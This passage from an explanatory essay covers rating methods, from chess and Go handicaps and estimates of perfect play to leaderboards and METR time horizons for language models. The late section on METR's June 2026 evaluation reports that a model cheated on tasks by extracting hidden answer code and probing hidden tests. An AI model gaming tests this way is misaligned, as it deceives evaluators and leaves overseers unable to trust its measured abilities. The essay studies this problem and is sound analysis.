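| Variant trained only on chess puzzles | −258.0 ± 9.1 | 2079 | 2116 | 2153 |

The anchor's error moves both ratings together and leaves the gap between them at 275 points. More games between the variants would narrow the margins of 8 and 9 points but not the anchor's margin of 37. That is fine for the paper's purpose of finding the best way to train, but it matters when a variant is compared with a player outside the group. Against a human rated 2400, the original network would have an expected score of 46% if its rating were 2374, making the human the favourite, but 52% if its rating were 2411, making the network the favourite. The margin of 37 also leaves out the difference between pools, which was almost 600 points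 for the 2024 model.

### Odds games and handicap stones

Level games between humans and the best engines would be too one-sided to measure the difference in strength well. Organizers can bring the score back towards 50% by giving the human a head start. In chess, the engine begins without one of its pieces, as Leela has done in matches with grandmasters since 2024. In Go, the weaker player gets handicap stones. These results measure the strength of the handicapped engine, so to estimate the strength of the full engine, we also need to know how many rating points the handicap is worth.

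Regan's data on human chess games show why no single figure will do. He compared Stockfish's evaluation of positions, v, with the share of points that players went on to score from them, and found that a curve of this form fits almost perfectly:

expected score = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + e^(−B × v))

A is small and accounts for players sometimes failing to win completely won positions. B measures how reliably players turn an advantage into points. If we ignore A, an advantage of v has the same effect on the score as a rating lead of 174 × B × v. Regan found that B is about 60% larger for players rated in the 2600s than for players in the 1600s, so an advantage equivalent to a 100-point lead between two club players is equivalent to a lead of about 160 points between two grandmasters.

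Odds games are also hard to convert into ratings because the two sides have very different values of B. Suppose an engine gives a knight to grandmasters rated 2600 and scores 50%. If the knight is worth 500 points in such games, the engine's rating is 3100. If it is worth 1,000, the rating is 3600. Knight-odds games between equal grandmasters would give one value for the knight, and those between equal engines would probably give a much larger one, but neither matches a game between an engine and a grandmaster with an extra knight. Only level games between the engine and grandmasters could settle the value, and the handicap is meant to replace those games.

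Go has far more data, because handicaps are part of ordinary play. In a 2018 forum thread, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, Spight explains that Go players traditionally took one rank to equal one handicap stone, but modern ranks come from even games and don't necessarily give the proper handicap. Some rating systems include the old rule in their formula. The Australian Go Association's *aga rating system* counts each stone as 100 points and ignores games with more than six handicap stones.

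Those 100 points are not Elo points, but the forum user jlt, in the same thread, converted them to Elo using the results of European tournament games from 2003 to 2018. A rank is one step on the amateur scale, which runs from 20 kyu up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan.

| Level | Elo value of one rank |
|---|---|
| 15 kyu | 57 |
| 5 to 10 kyu | 50 |
| 2 kyu | 72 |
| 1 dan | 102 |
| 3 dan | 117 |
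| 6 dan | 220 |

If one stone makes up for one rank, a stone is worth four times as much to a 6 dan as to a 7 kyu. The figure for 6 dan may be too high, because 7 dan is the table's top rank and so includes players who would otherwise rank higher. Still, stones clearly decide more games as players improve, just as advantages do in chess.

The European records also include handicap games, in which the stronger player had a dan rank. They give the weaker player's score for different handicaps:

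| Ranks between the players | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 30% | 40% | |
| 4 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 40% |
| 5 | 9% | 16% | 26% | 31% |

A handicap of one stone only means that the weaker player moves first without giving the opponent the usual compensation points. The second stone is worth 106 to 128 Elo points, the third 77 to 110, and the fourth 44 to 63. Some cells contain fewer than 100 games. jlt also suspected a selection bias, since players may agree to a handicap mainly when they think the real difference in strength is larger than their ranks show. He concluded that the data weren't precise enough to determine how many stones one rank is worth.

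DeepMind's statements about AlphaGo imply that a stone is worth many more rating points. AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones and was rated 595 points higher, or about 200 points per stone. AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three stones and was rated 1,119 points higher, or about 370 per stone. The second figure could be larger because a stone should be worth more to stronger programs, and self-play inflation could also have widened the gap. Separating these explanations would require games against outside opponents.

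An engine may also play a handicap game worse than its strength in even games suggests. A user called Uberdude described Leela Zero's games against Haylee, a Go player he thought a little weaker than Fan Hui. Leela Zero crushed her in an even game and again when she had two stones. He would have expected a human who won like that to beat her with three stones too, but she won easily because Leela Zero began to play silly moves. A likely reason is that a program that chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning rates good and bad moves almost the same when it is likely to lose anyway. Another user, lightvector, wrote that strong Go programs scale quite differently from humans in handicap games, even when programmers adjust the compensation points during the game to make the position look closer than it is.

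Odds games can still give a rating on the human scale without any conversion, if we treat the handicapped engine as a separate player. An engine that scores 50% without a knight against grandmasters rated 2600 has a rating of 2600 in that form, with the same kind of margin of error as a human who played as many games. With 100 games, a third of them drawn, the margin would be about 56 points either way, and anyone could check the rating by arranging more games. The full engine must be stronger, so 2600 is a lower bound on its rating. If the engine later scored 50% without a rook against the same grandmasters, the bound would stay at 2600 although the engine had improved, and the size of the improvement would again depend on what a rook and a knight are worth.

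## How close are the best engines to perfect play?

Perfect play never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. Nobody knows how to play chess perfectly from the opening, but ratings have a limit because no player can make fewer than zero mistakes. A perfect player's lead over an engine that makes few mistakes must therefore be small.

If chess is a draw, as most people who study it believe, a perfect player never loses. An engine loses to it only after a mistake that turns a drawn position into a lost one. If the engine makes one such mistake in every ten games, it draws 90% of its games and loses 10%. Its score is then 45%, which puts it only 35 Elo points below the perfect player.

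| Games in which the engine makes one half-point mistake | Its score against a perfect player | Distance from perfection in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 3 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 89 |
| 40% | 30% | 147 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |

The table also applies to unbalanced openings if the players play each one twice, swapping colours. Two perfect players would split every pair 1–1 whatever the opening, so only the engine's mistakes take its score below 50%.

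The high draw rate between engines is a sign of strength only if chess is a draw with perfect play. If White could force a win from the starting position, then in a match where two engines drew every game, White would have made a mistake in each one. Against a perfect player, either engine would draw at best with White and lose every game with Black. It would score at most 25%, which would put it at least 191 rating points below the perfect player.

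### A ceiling that moves

An engine that errs in 10% of its games from quiet openings may err in 40% from sharp ones, where a single mistake decides the game. According to the table, its distance from perfect play would then grow from 35 points to 147, though the engine is the same. A rating ceiling estimated this way therefore depends on the choice of openings as well as on the game.

In the forum thread *Perfect play*, Uri Blass argued that a perfect player has no rating until we know whom it plays, and whom those opponents play. He also pointed out that a perfect player can choose weak moves, as long as none of them loses. Stockfish would rarely face a difficult decision against such a player and would usually draw.

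In a pool with weaker engines, this harmless perfect player could rank below Stockfish. If it scored 60% against an engine rated 3000, Stockfish scored 97% against the same engine, and neither played any other games, the formula would rate the perfect player at 3070 and Stockfish at about 3600. Another perfect player, one that picks the drawing moves that cause its opponents the most trouble, would be rated much higher. Laskos replied to Blass that a tester could settle on one simple perfect player and match it against engines rated 3200, 3400, 3600 and so on, which would give a definite rating for that player only.

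### Estimates from 3500 to 5200

The most recent estimate comes from Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, who argued in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that chess is a draw and that a player rated around 4000 can always force one, so nobody will ever exceed that rating. He gave no calculation. Most of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT, which he asked to draw a rating curve that levels off at 4000. His argument is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it supports a ceiling of 3700 or 4500 equally well.

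One of his readers, jbuczyna, remembered calculating a figure of 3800 around 2010 but now thinks 3700 may be closer. The share of draws in computer games rose as engines grew stronger and had more time, and jbuczyna extrapolated this trend to the point where every game is drawn.

Others have applied the same method to different games and got different ratings. A user called osintx reported in *The rating of a perfect player* that in 2004 human games had given 3500 and computer games about 4000, and attributed the difference to humans agreeing to draws early. In the thread where Blass objected, a user called megamau fitted a straight line to CCRL's games and got 4400. A parabola fitted the data better, but Laskos preferred the line because he suspected that many of the strongest engines were related and drew with one another too often. Using this and other approaches, he estimated that perfect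 play would rate between 3800 and 5000 on CCRL's scale. jeremyRutman's *God's chess rating* gives 5200 as a lower limit.

Draws also become more common when the same engines get more time. The Chess Programming Wiki lists CCRL draw rates of 31.0% for games at 40/4 and 37.2% at 40/40. A line fitted to draw rates in the slower games will tend to reach 100% at a lower rating.

Laskos also used thinking time to estimate how close engines are to perfect play. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller repeatedly doubled the thinking time of the engine Komodo 9.3 and played 3,000 games at each step. *Doubling of time control* (2016) reports that the first doubling gained 144 Elo and the second another 133. In the same source, Laskos extrapolated this decline and predicted that at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, Komodo would gain nothing from a doubling and would draw all its games against itself. He later withdrew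 some of his more general claims about how these quantities are related.

Regan based his estimate on human players. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), he suggested that perfect play might be rated as low as 3600, since that would only require Viswanathan Anand, then the world champion, to draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player. That is a score of 1%, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points and puts the ceiling at 3598 for a player rated 2800. The estimate is weak because nobody has observed this draw rate. If the champion drew only one game in 500, the ceiling would be 4000.

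### Ratings already above the ceiling

Several published ratings are higher than these estimates. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on CCRL's Fischer Random list, above Friedel's limit. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 had already passed 4000 on some lists. Regan's 3600 is lower than both Stockfish 18's 3665 at the longest time control in Computer Chess Index (2026) and Stockfish 17.1's 3792 on CCRL's Blitz list.

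None of this refutes the estimates, because the numbers are on different scales. The 4093, for example, would be about 3820 if measured from the zero point of CCRL's Chess324 list. Regan's figure is on FIDE's scale, and no engine list has been tied to that scale for two decades.

Draw rates are a fairer test of the forum estimates. The twelve highest-rated engines on CCRL's Blitz list are all above 3700, yet they draw only 75% to 90% of their games. This is evidence against the estimate that all games are drawn at 3700 to 3800. The evidence is weak because the games are fast, Laskos was predicting Komodo's games against itself, and CCRL's new draw setting has since stretched the scale.

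### From a player's errors to a rating

Regan has also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play without using game results. He used intrinsic ratings, which are calculated from the quality of a player's moves, as judged by an engine. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) started from games between players of known strength, both rated within about ten points of a round number such as 2700 or 2600. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

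The engine Rybka 3 then evaluated up to 50 legal moves in every remaining position. The alternatives matter because some good moves are easy to find. A player who picks the only move that saves the game may have had little choice. If five moves are nearly equal in value, each should be played about 20% of the time.

The error of a move is its value subtracted from the value of the best move. Human players make larger errors when one side is already ahead, so Regan and Haworth scale the errors down in such positions. For a move that leaves the player's advantage at v instead of v0, the scaled error is

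δ = ln(1 + v0) − ln(1 + v)

when both values are positive. Letting an advantage of 0.3 pawns slip to zero costs 0.26. Letting 2.3 slip to 2.0 costs 0.10.

The next step is a model of how a player chooses. It assigns every move a probability p, which depends on the best move's probability p0 and on two numbers that describe the player:

p = p0^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

The number s, for sensitivity, is small for players who notice small differences in value. The number c, for consistency, is large for players who seldom choose poor moves. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes p0. Take a level position with only three moves, of which one is best, one loses about a tenth of a pawn and one about a third. With the values of s and c that Regan and Haworth fitted to players rated 2700 and 1600, the rounded probabilities are:

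| Move | Scaled error | Player rated 2700 | Player rated 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 66% | 58% |
| A tenth of a pawn worse | 0.1 | 28% | 29% |
| A third of a pawn worse | 0.3 | 5% | 13% |

To rate someone, the researchers run this in reverse and look for the s and c that best explain the moves the person played. They then calculate the average error that a player with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. Using the same positions for everybody keeps a player from looking good merely because the games were easy. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, fitted a straight line through the results for players rated 2200 to 2700:

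intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15413 × average scaled error

On this line, an average error of 0.07 gives a rating of 2492, and an average error of zero gives 3571, which is Regan's other estimate of perfect play. The line is based on players whose ratings span 500 points, and it has to be extended about 870 points beyond the best of them to reach 3571.

The method works well for humans when there are enough moves. Regan and colleagues used 45,870 moves from twenty elite tournaments to estimate a rating of 2744, close to the players' average rating of 2760. The method is much less precise for one person in one event. At the 2011 Canadian Open, one player's intrinsic rating was 455 points above the rating implied by his results, and another's was 441 points below.

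### The judge's own strength

The method needs a judge much stronger than the player, because the judge defines what an error is. If a player finds a better move than the judge, the formula counts it as a mistake. Regan and Haworth wanted Rybka to be "relatively omniscient" compared with the people it judged, but they could run it only to a depth of 13, where they estimated its strength at 2650 to 2700, below that of the best humans at the time.

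Rybka at depth 13, the engine used to judge moves, would always agree with itself, so its average error would be zero and its intrinsic rating would be 3571, some 900 points above its estimated strength. A far better engine would disagree with Rybka on some moves and would be rated lower. The line relating human players' ratings to their average errors reaches zero error at 3571. Zero error here means complete agreement with Rybka, so the figure is close to meaningless for an engine like Stockfish.

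Analysing games with a stronger engine hasn't settled what rating perfect play would have. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from Regan's University at Buffalo seminar, puts the engine analysis he now uses at a strength of 3100 to 3200 and extrapolates two simple measures to perfect play. Extrapolating the rate at which players choose the engine's first move to 100% gives a rating above 5000. Extrapolating the average scaled error to zero gave 3193 for games from the second half of 2024, hundreds of points below any current estimate for Stockfish. A curve fitted to games from January 2025 gave about 3500.

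Regan explains the 5000 figure by noting that even major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the depths he uses, so perfect play shouldn't mean 100% agreement. He concludes that, for both measures, any figure above 3100 needs other evidence. Even with that limit, the measures can tell a human from a computer in most cases, which is useful for detecting cheats.

In the same notes he also estimates the ceiling another way. He calls a player top-class if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best engines are top-class on ordinary hardware, at a time control of two hours plus 30 seconds a move and with a little randomness so that opponents can't prepare for them. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it. He puts the ceiling in the 3800s at most and treats 3500 to 4000 as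 a reasonable range.

The arithmetic is correct, but the condition is hard to meet because "every possible opponent" includes those built to exploit one engine's blind spots. In Go, such opponents have beaten programs that were otherwise far stronger.

### What more thinking time still buys

If the best engines were close to perfect, extra thinking time would hardly help them. Blass claimed in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that doubling an engine's speed was once worth something like 70 Elo and is now worth almost nothing to the top engines. Older tests show gains of that size. In an early entry in *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, one version played against itself, with one side getting eight times as much time. The side with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo, or 73 for each doubling.

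Newer tests in the same collection show how much the answer depends on the openings. Stockfish 17 played 71,680-game matches at a fixed speed against Stockfish 14, which had the same time in one match and four or eight times as much in others. The table shows how much Stockfish 14 gained from each doubling of its time.

| Stockfish 17's time | Openings | Gain per doubling, from equal time to 4 times | Gain from 4 to 8 times |
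|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 a move | Unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 10 seconds + 0.1 a move | Balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 a move | Unbalanced | 38 | 42 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 a move | Balanced | 26 | 12 |

With balanced openings, the gain from a doubling shrinks by about half in each set of matches and falls to 12 Elo in one-minute games, so Blass's claim may well hold for long games. With unbalanced openings, the last doubling is worth as much as the earlier ones. The gain per doubling still falls from about 60 points to about 40 as the games get slower, which is a real decline. The rest of the decline seen with balanced openings comes from draws, which hide much of a better player's advantage. The programmer Adam Hair had made the same point in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, after finding that the gains fell much less if he left out drawn games.

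Stockfish's developers compare versions without using Elo by estimating how much more time the weaker one needs to break even. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games, so by this measure the gap widens with more time. In games from balanced openings alone, the gap appears to narrow, because Stockfish 14's deficit falls from 108 Elo in ten-second games to 72 in one-minute games.

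The matches also give a minimum for the number of mistakes. A perfect player never loses a pair of games from the same opening, so an engine that loses a pair has made at least one mistake. Stockfish 17 lost 2% of the pairs from balanced openings and 12% from unbalanced ones against Stockfish 14, which had eight times as much time. The true error rate must be higher, since Stockfish 14 will have failed to punish some mistakes. Engines still make mistakes on much better hardware, since Leela won five of the 50 pairs in TCEC's Season 28 final. The best engines may be within a few dozen Elo of perfect play in quiet positions, but they still have measurable room to improve in sharp ones.

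Newer versions also gain less at longer time controls. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 227 points from version 12 to version 18 at the shortest time control, but only 135 at the longest. Even so, according to its release notes, Stockfish 17.1 won nearly two game pairs for each one it lost against its predecessor. Stockfish already plays endgames with few pieces almost perfectly. Endgame tables, which hold the exact result of every such position, added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11 in fast games but less than 3 to Stockfish 15.

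Weaker engines show no sign of a ceiling. Alsakka (2026) reports that a small neural network steadily gained about 55 Elo for each doubling of its search, up to a rating of 2967, where the experiment stopped.

### Hex, where the top is known

When gains in playing strength flatten in chess, nobody can tell whether the engine is close to perfect play or its method has reached its limit. Telling these apart requires a game in which the engine can play against a perfect opponent, such as Hex on small boards. Hex is a game without draws in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

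Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Every version played 1,024 games against every other on its board, half with each colour, because moving first is an advantage. MoHex, an older program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones fixed its rating at zero, so every imperfect player has a negative rating.

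The results follow the same pattern on every board. Models trained with very little computation play about as badly as a random player. With more training computation, their strength rises in a nearly straight line, by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase, until it levels off at zero. While strength is still rising, a model with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. Jones notes that this matches a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has computation and the highest number wins. The match is approximate, since 500 Elo per tenfold increase implies that the player with twice as much computation wins about 70% of games.

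Each extra row and column multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Reaching perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. A model trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength.

The fixed zero gives these ratings two advantages over chess ratings. First, they show how much a player could still gain, since a rating of −50 on any board means a score of 43% against a perfect player. Second, boards of different sizes share a zero even though they are separate rating pools, so Jones could fit a single formula to all of them and check that results from small boards predict those on larger ones. The prediction error fell exponentially with each board size added to the fit.

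The zero point is also somewhat uncertain. Jones's best models played only 128 games against MoHex on each board, so the 90% range for a score near 50% is about seven percentage points either way, or 50 Elo. He also worried that non-transitive results might distort ratings from a large pool of models. As a check, he rated every model by 64,000 games against a single top model. The results were noisier and the slope was 600 Elo instead of about 500, but the shape was the same. On a 9×9 board, a random player is about 2,000 Elo below perfect play and should win about one game in 100,000, so even 64,000 games are too few to rate the weakest models this way.

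Hex also has no draws to flatten the curve near the top, and Jones doesn't know whether the smooth climb would appear in other games. The method works only up to 9×9, the largest board on which MoHex plays perfectly. On larger boards, his formula still predicts how much computation perfect play should take, but there would be no perfect opponent to test whether a model had reached it.

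## Do these methods work for language models and AI agents?

Testers can rate chess engines without a human judge because the games meet four conditions. The rules determine who has won. Every engine has opponents of about its own strength. Games take so little computing time that Stockfish's developers can play 100,000 of them to test one small change. And both sides get the same openings and thinking time, on hardware that testers try to match.

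Language models (the programs behind chatbots) and AI agents (language models that can use a computer to carry out tasks) only partly meet these conditions. In 2026 people compare them in four main ways. Visitors to the website LMArena vote on which of two answers they prefer. Game Arena, run by Google's data-science platform Kaggle, has models play each other at chess and other games. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before an agent will probably fail at it. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

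| Method | What decides a result | What a model competes against | What a further result costs | Where conditions can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine match | Rules of the game | Engines of similar strength | Seconds to hours of computing | Hardware |
| LMArena | A visitor's preference | Other models | One vote | Private tests, unequal exposure |
| Game Arena | Rules of the game | Other models | One game | Treatment of illegal moves |
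| METR's time horizons | Automatic checks, plus human review for cheating | Tasks timed by people | Many hours of expert work for each long task | Tools and computing budget |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Answer keys and automatic checks | Benchmarks | One benchmark run | Test set-ups |

### Votes by people who can't check the answer

LMArena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question or request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or for a tie. The operators treat each vote as a game and fit ratings to all the votes together with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same curve as the Elo formula.

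This calculation doesn't require voters to know more than the models do. The ratings stay well defined however good the models become, but they measure which answers people prefer. Preference is close to quality when voters can recognise a good answer, for instance when they asked for a joke or a program they can run. When they can't, they have to judge by things like tone, length and layout.

Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 70%, and visitors can check the answers to one question in five. When they can check and only one model is right, they vote for it. In all other cases, 60% of them prefer B because its answers read better. A then gets only 43% of the votes, and B's rating is 51 points higher. If visitors could check every answer, A would lead by 24 points. More votes would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct the gap, just as more games don't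 correct for a badly set clock on a rating list.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation to AI companies, reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If there were no ties, coin tosses would also have produced about 50% disagreement, so the figure implies that votes carry no information about quality. That is hard to believe of the whole site, and Surge AI isn't a neutral judge because it competes for evaluation work. Still, the review included a fluent wrong answer that won despite making up something that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*.

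### Choosing the best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found that LMArena let companies privately test several variants of a model before its release and then publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the highest of several scores favours lucky ones, as with Leela Zero's promoted networks. Suppose a company enters fifty identical copies of a model, each copy gets 3,000 votes, and two fifths of the votes are ties. Each rating then has a standard error of about 5 Elo points, and the luckiest copy's rating will on average be about 11 points too high. The operators of Arena give the same figure for 50 tests and 3,000 votes in their reply to the paper. They add, correctly, that the bias disappears as new votes come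 in. Another 3,000 votes for the chosen copy would halve it.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, private testing raises a score by more than 100 points. The operators object that the simulated scores come from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. But real variants do differ in strength. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points, the best of 27 will be about 100 points above the average, and new votes won't reduce that lead.

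The operators regard such a lead as a real improvement and think it good that LMArena helps companies find their best model. Voters do prefer the variant, but it may not be better at anything else. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and when asked what time it was, that version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer.

The operators first responded that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that this skipped the point he found most interesting. If companies can enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best, the site rewards gaming and hides how well each company is doing. The operators later promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would call its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new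 votes. The new votes correct for a lucky early score, but the other variants' scores stay hidden. Singh and colleagues want the operators to publish every result permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

Some of the other disputes are smaller than they look. For example, the operators object that the paper puts open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, and say the true figure is 40.9%. The paper reports that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model but not everything used to make it, received another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to the operators' figure.

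Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of LMArena data. Raising that data's share of the training set from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo. LMArena's operators answer that the gain doesn't carry over to LMArena, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model rather than by human voters. They are right that the 200-point figure doesn't carry over, but the experiment does show that a company gains on prompts like LMArena's by training on them. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all the data. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena, as the paper discloses.

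LMArena retires models, whereas CCRL keeps old engines in its pool. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently removed, while the official list had 47. A retired model's rating depends on the opponents it happened to meet before its removal, so if results aren't additive, different opponents would have given it a different rating. The operators have promised to mark retired models. They also say they show the best models more often to improve the experience for users. This gives those models narrower error margins.

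### Language models at chess

Game Arena comes closest to an engine tournament, since the rules of the game decide the result. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a planned all-play-all system with over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Chessdom reported that the first chess ranking used at least 40 matches per pairing. The models received the position as text and had no tools, so they couldn't consult an engine.

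Forty games between two models give a margin of error of about 110 Elo either way if few are drawn. Eight models played in the exhibition that opened the project. If each played every other model 40 times, it would have 280 games and a margin of about 41 points, which is enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not models close in strength. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition, which was a knockout with far fewer games.

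Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later reported Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of the chess ratings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. This order is probably out of date, because METR had added the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro to its own chart by April 2026. Google owns the platform and makes the two leading models, but this matters less than it would in a ranking based on votes, because the rules of chess decide who wins.

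They can, however, influence what happens after an illegal move. Engines almost never make one, but language models do, and Chessdom notes that the first event did not check whether moves were legal. *ChessBench* (2026), a paper credited to the chatbot Claude.ai, reports that the model Claude Opus's share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when it received a list of them. The figure needs confirmation from a human researcher. If it is roughly right, a model's chess rating depends heavily on whether an illegal move loses the game, whether the model may try again and whether it gets the list.

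No language model plays near the engines' level. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*, published just after the site reported Stockfish passing 3700, describes the models as still far from TCEC. Game Arena's results can't measure this gap because the models and the engines form separate pools, and a direct match would be too lopsided to measure it. Testers could link the pools by having each model play weakened engines, such as the Komodo settings that Kaufman rated from 1531 upwards, until they found a setting it scored evenly against.

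Game Arena has also added Werewolf, in which teams of models talk to one another and try to work out who is secretly working against them. Each game still has a winner, but a model's result also depends on its teammates and on which players are easily fooled. This makes Elo's assumption that a given rating gap always predicts the same expected score harder to defend than in chess.

### Human hours as the scale

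METR gives its results in units of human time. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled professionals to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve of this form:

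chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If k is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours succeeds at 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. This is the Elo curve, with tasks as opponents and the logarithm of human time as their rating.

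The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

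The tasks also affect how much progress the scale shows, as openings do in chess. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its suite with a larger one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although no model had changed. For models since 2023, the doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131.

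ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how errors in the human times affect the results. If the times are all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon moves by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time stays almost the same. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every time by the same factor is like adding 500 points to every engine's rating. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. However, METR says professionals who already know a project would probably be faster than its contractors, which would lower horizons. The doubling time is less reliable if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

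On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in a few results shift the estimate a lot. Lopsided matches are uninformative for the same reason.

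Chess lost its human opponents because a grandmaster can't beat Stockfish, however many games they play. METR's limit is instead the cost of human time, since a software engineer can still finish a 100-hour task. Fifty such tasks with three people on each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. METR can extend its scale as long as somebody pays for this work or METR accepts estimates instead of measured times, as it already does for some tasks. SSDF had no comparable way to extend its scale after 2000.

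Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Progress on tasks that a computer can check still looks exponential, but the models did worse where someone had to judge the result. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, welcomed the move to more creative tests. However, these tests again rely on human judges, and the work may become too good for them to assess.

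### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270

A chess engine can win only by making legal moves, but an AI agent works on a computer that also holds the test, so it may be able to cheat. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests.

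| How METR scores the detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and this gap depends entirely on a scoring decision. If figures double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for the original chart, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

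None of the three rules gives METR the measurement it wanted, because a model that cheats on a task leaves no evidence about whether it could have solved it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure tends to make the horizon too short, and counting it as a success tends to make it too long. Leaving it out removes the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the upper end of the range is more than five working years. METR considers none of the numbers robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which is like estimating an engine's strength from its results in another rating list's pool.

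Results from actual work give another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. An agent with an 11-hour horizon on METR's tasks should complete more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for coding the systems that run the models.

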